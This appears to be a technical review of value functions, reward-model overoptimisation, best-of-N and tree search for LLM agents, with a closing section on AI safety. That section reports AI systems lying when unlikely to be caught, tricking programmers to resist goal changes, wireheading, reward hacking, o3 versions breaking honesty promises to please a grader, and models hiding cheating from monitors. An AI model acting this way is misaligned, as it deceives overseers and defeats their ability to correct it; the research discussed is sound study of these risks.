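Ten answers is the best number here. The scorer misjudges only one answer in 100, but a group of 100 will probably contain such an answer, and the program will pick it. The average score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watches only the scores would not notice that the chosen answers are getting worse.

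Ordinary random errors do less damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze the case where true quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better in true quality. Choosing the top scorer from a larger set of answers then always raises quality on average, but by half as much as it raises the score. Quality falls only if the errors are worst among the highest-scoring answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to determine when this happens.

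### Measured over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues also measured the decline, which they call *overoptimisation*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, selected answers with the small models, and then graded the selected answers with the large one. The grades rose at first and then fell, following

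$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers to choose from, and $d$ measures how far the selected answers depart from what the model normally writes. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. The improvement peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that value. For example, an improvement that peaked at 10 answers would disappear at about 740.

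The researchers chose this formula using groups of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for groups of up to 60,000. Scorers trained on more data gave better results and less overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning against the same scorers also produced a rise and fall, which followed a slightly different formula.

Newer work confirms the basic pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula, which accounts for how much preference data the scorer learned from, explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N exploits a scorer's errors when N is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and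 fall on school mathematics problems, and showed that a more pessimistic score avoided the fall.

Similar failures can occur with actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot models with a deliberately flawed verifier. In one group of tasks, which the researchers picked because it showed the effect clearly, raising the number of candidate actions from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and raised safety violations from 10 to 18 per cent. On average across all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for a perfect verifier, so the flaws removed about half of the possible improvement.

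A verifier is under more optimisation pressure when it is used in training, because the policy changes in response to its errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward from a weak verifier rose sharply while the ratings of a stronger panel levelled off. With a verifier that agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, the reward stayed close to the panel's ratings.

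### Scoring individual steps

A *process reward model* scores the steps of an attempt before the attempt is finished. Some of these models classify each step as correct or incorrect, and others estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed from that step. Only the second kind estimates value, because a correct step, such as expanding a pair of brackets in an equation, may do nothing to help solve the problem.

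Checking a step can require long reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested step-by-step checking on difficult, open-ended mathematics. Letting a 20-billion-parameter model think longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9, but taking a majority vote over many shorter checks barely helped. A step scorer that uses little compute may therefore fail on the problems where developers need it most.

### Steering an answer as the model writes it

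*Value-guided decoding* uses a score to influence what a language model writes next. Charlie Snell and colleagues' implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) did this one token at a time. It learned token values from stored text and rewards, then multiplied the language model's probability for each token by $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the token's advantage and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and advantages of −0.5 and +0.5. With $\beta = 1$, their new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64 after rescaling to sum to 1, so the second token is now more likely.

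This method needs a value for every token the program considers, and many of these values differ only slightly. More recent systems often compare longer pieces of text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines beam search as keeping a fixed number of partial answers, extending each one, scoring the results and keeping the best.

*KARL* (2026) applies value-guided search to an agent that looks for obscure facts in a large collection of documents. The developers collected complete runs by the agent, marked each as a success or a failure, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict that outcome from every point in a run. When the agent works on a new question, it repeats three steps:

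1. The agent writes two versions of its next step, such as two search queries.
2. The value model estimates the chance of success after each.
3. The program keeps the better version and continues.

The program does 17 such runs and takes a vote over their answers, giving more weight to answers the value model rates higher. This raised accuracy from 59.6 to 70.4 per cent. The weighted vote beat both an ordinary vote and keeping only the highest-rated answer.

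The worked example suggests why voting is safer. In a group of 100 answers, about 30 are right and match one another, so their scores of 0.8 add up to 24. A single flawed answer totals only 0.95. The ordinary wrong answers have a larger combined total, but if they all differ, none of them wins. Voting only works when the program can tell that two answers are the same, which is easy for a name but hard for an essay.

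KARL's improvement also required far more computation than a single run. A related version of the agent, trained on two tasks instead of one, reached 69.5 per cent without a value model by reading 20 of its own answers and then writing a final one. The two versions had different training and budgets, so the 0.9-point lead of the version with a value model is weak evidence for using one.

### Tree search over actions

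In a tree search, the program can return to an earlier situation and try something else. It might open a product page, find that the price is too high, and go back to the search results. The program chooses which branches to extend much as AlphaZero does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that one such method uses 10 to 50 times the usual computation per task.

*WebOperator* (2025) compares tree-search agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. All the agents used GPT-4o. With a budget of 20 search steps, WebOperator completed 54.6 per cent of the tasks, while two earlier systems completed 35.8 and 37.2 per cent. With 10 steps, fewer than the earlier systems used, it still completed 42.7 per cent. Because all three systems use search, the comparison shows that WebOperator searches better, but not how much its value estimates contribute. Its method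 for backtracking safely could also explain some of the improvement.

The action a search chooses also depends on how it combines its estimates. Suppose an action has four continuations, three rated −0.5 and one rated 0.8. The average is −0.18 and the maximum is 0.8. *Agent Alpha* uses the maximum because earlier high scores can keep an average high even after a serious mistake. But if the 0.8 is a scoring error, the search will follow it anyway. Q-learning tends to overestimate values for the same reason, since it also takes the maximum of estimates that contain errors.

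Many agents can't return to an earlier state. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* why this is hard for coding agents that run in Docker containers, the isolated environments developers commonly use. Software for saving a container's state can't reliably restore shared memory or background processes. Repeating all the commands in a new container takes time and may lead to a different state. An agent on a customer's computer also can't take back an email it has sent.

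### Why DeepSeek abandoned both methods

DeepSeek's researchers tried process rewards and tree search early in developing their reasoning model R1 and gave up on both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons. In general reasoning, they found it hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected the policy to exploit any learned step scorer, which they would then have to keep retraining.

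Tree search over text had far more possible continuations to consider than in chess. The researchers limited how many times the search could extend each position, but this could trap the model in a local optimum, an answer better than similar ones but not necessarily the best. The search also needed an accurate value model, which was hard to train, so they couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's steady self-improvement.

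These were mainly obstacles to training a model. The policy can't learn the weaknesses of a scorer that only picks one of four actions at run time, and a developer can limit the scorer to tasks with clear steps. Tree search has since worked in training on a smaller scale. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 62.95 per cent on mathematics benchmarks after 50 extra training steps with tree search, compared with 61.78 per cent after 325 ordinary steps. The obstacles therefore aren't universal, but a small model's success on mathematics doesn't resolve DeepSeek's concerns about general reasoning.

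### Q-functions for whole actions

An agent that can't go back can still compare actions before it carries one out. The natural unit for this is a complete message, click or tool call. A task with 20 turns of 500 tokens has 10,000 token choices but only 20 actions, so credit for the result has far fewer steps to cross. Yifei Zhou and colleagues' ArCHer (2024) trains a critic at this level and a policy that writes the individual tokens. As Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, describe it, the critic learns two functions with these targets:

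$$Q(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\,Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $a$ is a whole action.

The blog post *Generalizable Value Functions and Emotions (?)* points out that a critic used in training needs only to rate situations, whereas a Q-function used to choose actions must distinguish between them. Bai and colleagues found this hard to achieve with agents that operate an Android phone from screenshots. When they built a Q-function on an ordinary image-and-language model, its estimates depended too little on the action, and clicks in different places got nearly the same value.

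They solved this by first training the model to predict whether an action would noticeably change the screen. They then froze the model and trained a small network on top of it, with about 1 per cent of the parameters, to estimate $Q$ from stored runs. For each stored screen, they sampled 16 actions from the policy and trained it to imitate the highest-rated one if that action's advantage was positive.

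On web-shopping tasks, the resulting agent succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time. An earlier method that learned only state values succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time when trained on stored runs, and 57.3 per cent when it could also practise on the phone. Without the stage that predicts screen changes, Digi-Q reached only 31.9 per cent. Training the Q-function on complete returns instead of bootstrapping gave 37.5 per cent, so bootstrapping mattered a great deal here, unlike in most of the language-model training described earlier. The finished agent chooses actions without using the Q-function.

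Zainullina and colleagues trained a critic with 70 billion parameters on 80,000 runs by coding agents, then used it to choose an agent's actions at run time. At each turn, the agent proposed four actions, the critic estimated how likely each was to lead to a solution, and the agent carried out the one with the highest estimate. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate from 22.8 to 32.4 per cent.

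Using the critic to pick from five complete runs gave almost the same result, 32.3 per cent. Picking individual actions should take less compute, because an agent uses most of its compute rereading its history, and four short proposals can share one reading. Using the critic both to pick actions and to pick from ten complete runs gave 44.1 per cent.

Proposing more than eight actions didn't help, because the critic couldn't distinguish them well enough. Letting the critic choose the actions also raised its average value estimates for runs that failed. Zainullina and colleagues call this "value hacking" and suggest retraining the critic on such runs.

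### Letting an ordinary model choose the action

Developers can avoid training a critic by asking another language model which action looks best. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands. A 35-billion-parameter agent proposed eight actions at each turn, and a stronger model picked one. This raised the agent's success rate from 47.5 to 55.2 per cent and cut the number of turns by about half, but it used 8.2 to 8.7 times as many tokens.

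The stronger models tended to choose actions that edited files or ran tests, and they avoided repeating failed commands. But they solve more than 80 per cent of these tasks on their own, so a developer with access to one could often get better results by using it as the agent. A larger agent gained less, rising from 73.3 to 77.9 per cent with four proposals and to only 76.7 per cent with eight.

Bhandari and colleagues also give a condition for when such choices help. If $\pi$ is the original agent and $\pi_N$ the agent with the selector, the new agent is at least as good whenever

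$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_N}\bigl[A^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr] \ge 0$$

The selected actions must be at least as good as the original agent's, on average, over the situations the new agent reaches, so the selector can make mistakes in some situations. A reliable ranking of actions is enough, so even steering an agent at run time doesn't strictly require an explicit value estimate.

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, found that when a model judged its own proposed actions, comparing them in pairs worked better than scoring each one separately. Their 9-billion-parameter agent alone solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on a smaller terminal benchmark. When the same model judged eight proposed actions, comparing pairs raised this to 54.8 per cent and judging the whole list at once raised it to 51.0 per cent. Scoring each action separately did only slightly better than judging the list. Comparing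 every pair takes 28 model calls, while judging the list takes one.

They also compared these methods with the alternative of spending more on complete runs.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One run, no checking | 50.0% |
| Best of 3 runs | 55.1% |
| Best of 5 runs | 57.1% |
| Best of 7 runs | 59.2% |
| One run, trained verifier chooses each action | 57.1% |
| Best of 3 runs, trained verifier chooses each action | 66.3% |
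| One run, GPT-5.6 Sol chooses each action | 68.0% |

The trained verifier is the 9-billion-parameter model after it learned to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons. Using it in a single run matched picking the best of five runs, at about a third of the estimated token cost. Combining it with picking the best of three runs beat the best of seven, also for less money. But a weak judge can lower the success rate. With a 4-billion-parameter model, picking from three runs reduced it from 38.8 to 34.7 per cent.

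### Checking only some actions

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, reduce the cost by checking only actions that look doubtful. If an ordinary run spends a share $x$ of its cost on reading and $y$ on writing, their estimate of the new cost, as a multiple of the old one, comes to

$$(1-z)\Bigl(1 + c\,\bigl[(n-1)(y+\alpha x) + x + \beta y\bigr]\Bigr)$$

plus the cost of deciding which steps to check. The agent makes $n$ proposals on a share $c$ of its steps. The number $\alpha$ is the relative price of rereading stored text, $\beta$ is the cost of the verifier's writing relative to the agent's, and $z$ is the share of steps saved. Suppose reading makes up 80 per cent of the cost, rereading costs a tenth as much, $\beta$ is 1, and the agent saves no steps. Three proposals at every step multiply the cost by 2.56. At one step in 25, they multiply it by only 1.06.

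Zou and colleagues tested this approach with two coding agents on all of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to an ordinary run.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of 3 runs, agent as judge | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Agent judges every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Untrained small model judges every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
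| Trained small verifier, selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice from 3 runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

The trained verifier checked fewer than 4 per cent of steps. It raised scores by about 1.7 points, not much more than the variation between repeated tests, and the reported costs don't include running the small verifier. The researchers chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 problems from the same benchmark, though they didn't tune it again for DeepSeek. The evidence that selective checking saves money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it solves more problems.

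Training the verifier added little for MiniMax. The untrained version reached 76.9 per cent with selective checking, at 1.20 times the ordinary cost. Training mattered more in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), where a trained 4-billion-parameter critic helped all six coding agents tested more than an untrained critic of the same size did.

### Whether written reasoning already does this job

A reasoning model can propose an approach, notice that it is failing and try another, in one long text. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes written reasoning as a greedy search guided by an unknown rule inside the model. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, began to reflect and explore alternatives even though its rewards covered only the correctness and format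 of its answers. This ability to change approach may be one reason external tree search is less attractive than it once was.

If reasoning is enough for an agent to choose its actions, a separate judge should help no more than the same amount of extra reasoning would. The results so far are mixed. Kang and colleagues' agent already reasoned before proposing each action, yet judging its own proposals in pairs still raised its success rate by 4.8 points. Zou and colleagues' agents gained almost nothing from judging every step themselves. Both studies mainly compared judging with extra runs, so a fairer test would let the agent spend the tokens used for judging on longer reasoning before each action.

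Researchers could also edit a model's written reasoning, changing a statement that its approach is failing to say that the approach looks promising. If the model then continues when it would otherwise have gone back, the written judgement is serving as a value estimate. If it goes back anyway, the decision depends on something else, perhaps an internal signal like the one Jiang and colleagues manipulated in Qwen.

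The model may instead backtrack out of habit. Researchers could test this by running it many times from different points in its reasoning and measuring how often it succeeds from each. A model that uses value information should change its approach more often when its chance of success has fallen and another approach would do better. If it changes just as often when its current approach is going well, its backtracking doesn't depend on value, and an outside scorer could still help it decide when to stop.

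## What an explicit value function changes for AI safety

Some safety researchers would like AI systems to have explicit value functions so that developers could see and change a system's goals. Others worry that a system built to search for highly rated plans is more dangerous than one that isn't.

### A place to inspect and edit

If an agent chooses by comparing value estimates, as the table-based agent in the two-state task does, changing an estimate can immediately change its choice. To get the same change from a trained policy, developers usually have to retrain it, and they can't be sure what else the retraining will alter.

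Developers can learn more from a value estimate if they split it by type of reward. Suppose an agent's reward is the sum of a reward for discovering something new and a reward for helping its user. Its value function is then the sum of a value function for each reward, so developers can train a separate critic for each one.

| Plan | Curiosity | Helpfulness | Total | Total with curiosity at half weight |
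|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the user's files | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Finish the user's report | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

A monitor could detect that the first plan scores well mainly because of curiosity, even if nobody understands the plan. Halving the weight on curiosity makes the agent switch to the second plan immediately. Safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that developers could do this with any actor–critic system. But the new totals are approximate, because the critics learned their forecasts from the agent's old behaviour.

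Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI alignment, proposes using the critic to set an AI's goals. He suspects that human preferences come largely from a similar system in the brain. Developers would prompt the AI to think about something like human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the concepts active at that moment to the critic. The critic would then give high ratings to plans that lead to flourishing and gradually train the policy to match. Herd doesn't claim this would solve alignment. Developers would still have to decide what the AI should want, find the right concepts inside it, and stop its values from shifting as it learned more.

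One reader objected that much of what an agent values is stored in its policy. For example, someone who has never tried heroin may avoid it all their life, although their brain would find it intensely rewarding. A researcher who examined only their reward circuitry would conclude that they want heroin. Herd replied that the critic also rates imagined outcomes, so it gives life as an addict a very low rating. But he accepted that people may act out of habit without involving the critic.

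The control a critic offers therefore depends on how the AI chooses its actions. If a language model acts without the critic that helped train it, editing that critic after training doesn't change the model's actions. Even when an agent does use its critic, a rating alone doesn't show why the critic gave it. The critic may rate an answer 0.9 because the answer is correct or because it would look correct to the grader.

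### When the value function departs from the reward

Byrnes has described how an explicit value function could go wrong in *brain-like AGI*, meaning artificial general intelligence that learns and plans roughly as he thinks people do. His model in *My AGI Threat Model* has four parts:

- A *world model* predicts what will happen.
- A *planner* proposes plans.
- A *value function* rates them.
- A *reward function* supplies the rewards that train the value function.

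The first three parts keep learning as long as the system runs, while programmers write the fourth. When the value function rates a plan highly, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the planner proposes another. The reward function affects the choice of plan only by training the value function, through something like temporal-difference learning.

The two functions also take different inputs. The reward function might check answers to mathematics problems or detect whether someone is pressing a button. The value function rates concepts in the world model, so it can give a high or low rating to the idea of rewriting the reward function, even if nothing like that has ever happened.

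Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026) gives the example of an AI that receives a negative reward for lying. Suppose the programmers subtract 10 from its reward whenever they catch a lie, and they catch every lie during training. The AI could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad, since both fit its experience. Later it considers a lie that would earn a reward of 1 and has a 1 per cent chance of being caught.

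| What the AI has learned | Rating of the lie |
|---|---|
| Lying costs 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Getting caught costs 10 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The true expected reward is 0.9, so the first value function is wrong by 9.9, but it keeps the AI honest. The second predicts the reward perfectly, but an AI using it lies whenever it expects not to be caught.

A value function that predicts reward more accurately isn't necessarily safer. Byrnes describes a Catch-22 in which a perfectly accurate value function would rate a plan to seize control of the reward signal very highly, while an inaccurate one is misaligned with the reward by definition. He concludes that developers should judge each change to the value function by whether it brings the AI's ratings closer to what they intended.

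The value function can also learn from a mistaken explanation. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, the victim will become nervous around Jessa. The AI's concepts may also change. An AI that aims to do what its programmer wants may later learn that people want contradictory things, and it isn't obvious what its goal would then become.

Byrnes's argument is about systems that plan with a learned value function and keep learning after release. He doesn't think these problems apply in the same way to current language models, which in his view get most of their abilities from imitation.

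### Searching for mistakes

Like Q-learning, a planner that picks the highest-rated plan tends to favour overestimates. Suppose it rates a million familiar plans and a thousand unfamiliar ones, all of which are actually worth 0. The ratings have random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar plans and 1 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest rating will be about 0.5 among the familiar plans and 3.2 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan, even though only about one plan in a thousand is unfamiliar.

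Byrnes similarly argues that a more intelligent planner has more new ideas, which a learned value function is most likely to misjudge. A policy that doesn't plan can also make mistakes in new situations, but it doesn't compare a million options and pick the one with the largest overestimate. Training a policy against a flawed scorer can still build the scorer's errors into the policy's behaviour, as the over-optimisation experiments showed.

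Planning may also give an agent a reason to protect its value function. Suppose the agent in the two-state task is in B and knows that its programmers are about to change its numbers so that it will gamble. By its current numbers, it expects 2 without the change and 1.5 with it, so preventing the change is worth 0.5. A planner with a detailed enough world model could make this calculation, but the ordinary table-based agent can't, because it has no model of its programmers or its own table. In Byrnes's example, an AI that wants to cure cancer predicts that letting a programmer change its goals would make a cure less likely, so it gives that plan a low rating and looks for another, such as tricking the programmer.

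The agent in B has no similar reason to raise its stored value for the safe option from 2 to 1,000, because by its current numbers it would still collect only 2 afterwards. An agent that values a high number for its own sake would have a reason to tamper in this way. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as a source of misalignment in reinforcement learning, along with badly specified rewards and situations that differ from training.

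An agent that understands its own learning could also influence what it learns. Byrnes compares this to people who leave their phone on the other side of the room so they won't be tempted to check it. They are arranging their future rewards to serve their current goal of getting work done. An AI could do the same to preserve a goal that its developers are trying to remove.

These incentives come from planning with a model that includes the agent itself. An explicit value function makes such planning easier, but a language model that weighs its options in writing could have the same incentives without one.

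### Limiting the search

If maximising an imperfect value estimate is dangerous, a designer can make the agent maximise less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, which starts from a probability distribution over actions that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as how likely people would be to take each action in the same situation. The agent ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, keeping their relative probabilities.

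In the best-of-N selection example, 30 per cent of a model's answers are right, 69 per cent are wrong in ways the scorer detects, and 1 per cent have a flaw that makes the scorer rate them highest. With $q = 0.1$, the top tenth consists of the flawed 1 per cent of answers and another 9 per cent that are right, so the agent picks a right answer 90 per cent of the time.

| Top fraction, q | Right answer | Flawed answer |
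|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.31 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

A maximiser would always pick a flawed answer if one was available. The quantiliser picks any given answer at most $1/q$ times as often as the original model would, so its expected harm is also at most $1/q$ times as great. This limit holds however wrong the value estimates are, even if the designer doesn't know where the errors are. Best-of-N has a similar limit, because the scorer can only choose a flawed answer if one appears among the $N$ candidates. With 10 candidates, the chance that one appears is 9.6 per cent.

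The limit is less reassuring over many decisions. If people in the agent's position would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ might cause one every 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. The limit also weakens quickly if the agent applies the method to one action at a time. With $q = 0.1$ at each of 20 steps, a harmful sequence could be up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as it would be if people chose the actions, so the limit is too loose to be useful. Choosing among complete plans is safer, but then the agent can only pick plans that somebody might plausibly have carried out.

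Another design has the agent do nothing if every plan's rating is below zero. The agent would be safe if its value function gave every disastrous plan a negative rating, including plans unlike any it had learned from. That is easier than rating every plan accurately, but the value function is most likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar plans.

### Whether a policy aims at reward

Leaving out the value function would remove this search, but the policy might still have dangerous goals, such as reward itself. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that we shouldn't assume a trained policy has reward as a goal.

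Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. If the AI later finds out about the button, it could predict that pressing the button would train it to do so more often. But this gives it no reason to press the button now, because its training has never strengthened a desire for button presses. Similarly, a policy trained by REINFORCE doesn't need to receive or predict the return to act.

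*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also distinguishes the reward function from a policy's goals. The reward function influences those goals, but they ultimately depend on how the policy represents the world. Turner's argument wouldn't apply to a planner programmed to rate plans by their predicted reward.

A policy can also exploit a badly designed reward without having any concept of reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this *reward-hacking* and distinguishes it from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model that could fake its test results but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.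 It behaves well, but might fake the results if it thought nobody was checking.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that training should favour reward-seeking in systems that understand their situation well enough. Whenever the grader rewards something other than what the developers wanted, a policy that tries to earn reward will outscore one that tries to do the task. Turner's argument is about the thoughts a policy has when it is rewarded, while Christiano's is about which policies score best over a long training run. We can't determine from theory alone which effect is stronger in a particular model.

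### Testing what a model aims at

Testing this is difficult because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Any difference between the copies' coding styles showed whose preference the model followed.

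The documents had to describe the preferences of both the grader and users. If they had described only the grader's, a model that cared about users might have inferred that users shared it. They also didn't describe how AI models behave, so the model had no example to copy. Højmark and colleagues preferred documents to instructions in the prompt because a model might recognise those as a test.

The researchers first checked the method on versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while preferences between the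 other parties changed little.

In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed the grader and the company's leadership wanted multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by 68 in the late one. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after reading one set of documents, which was about as often as before it read them. The large change came from the other set, which described the grader as wanting honesty and the company's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version became honest after reading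 that set.

Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the documents shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. Meinke, who worked on the original study, considers today's models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the Olmo result suggests that this depends on the model and how it was trained.

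Varied training may be one reason for the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely, because an AI system can apply it to every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most claims about how traits spread are still qualitative, and such measurements would make them easier to test.

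A toy calculation illustrates the argument about variety. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a million times rarer than habits specific to one kind of task, each rewarded use of a strategy doubles that strategy's weight, and training consists of 40 updates.

| Kinds of task | Doublings for each specific habit | Doublings for reward-seeking | Final ratio of reward-seeking to each habit |
|---|---|---|---|
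| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | about equal |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | about 1,000 to 1 |

But trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it would get 40 doublings too. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, so better graders should reduce the problem even if the tasks remain varied.

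The o3 results show that a policy can act on beliefs about reward without a separate value component to rate its options. They don't show whether o3 estimates how much reward each option will earn. A simple rule, such as "do what the grader prefers", would produce the same behaviour. Researchers could test which explanation is right by varying how much the grader rewards each option and how likely the grader is to check. A model that estimates reward should respond to both changes, while one that follows the rule should change its choice only when the grader prefers a different option.

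In either case, the late version of o3 resembles Byrnes's AI that learned to avoid getting caught. Its developers have no explicit value function to inspect or edit, so researchers have to infer its aims from experiments like this one or from probes of its internal activity.

Developers may be able to build a different kind of control into a policy. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheating during training. Penalising the cheating can teach a model to hide it, so they confined what the model learned from the detected cheating to a designated set of parameters, which they removed after training. This prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors, and it requires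 the monitor to catch at least some of the cheating.
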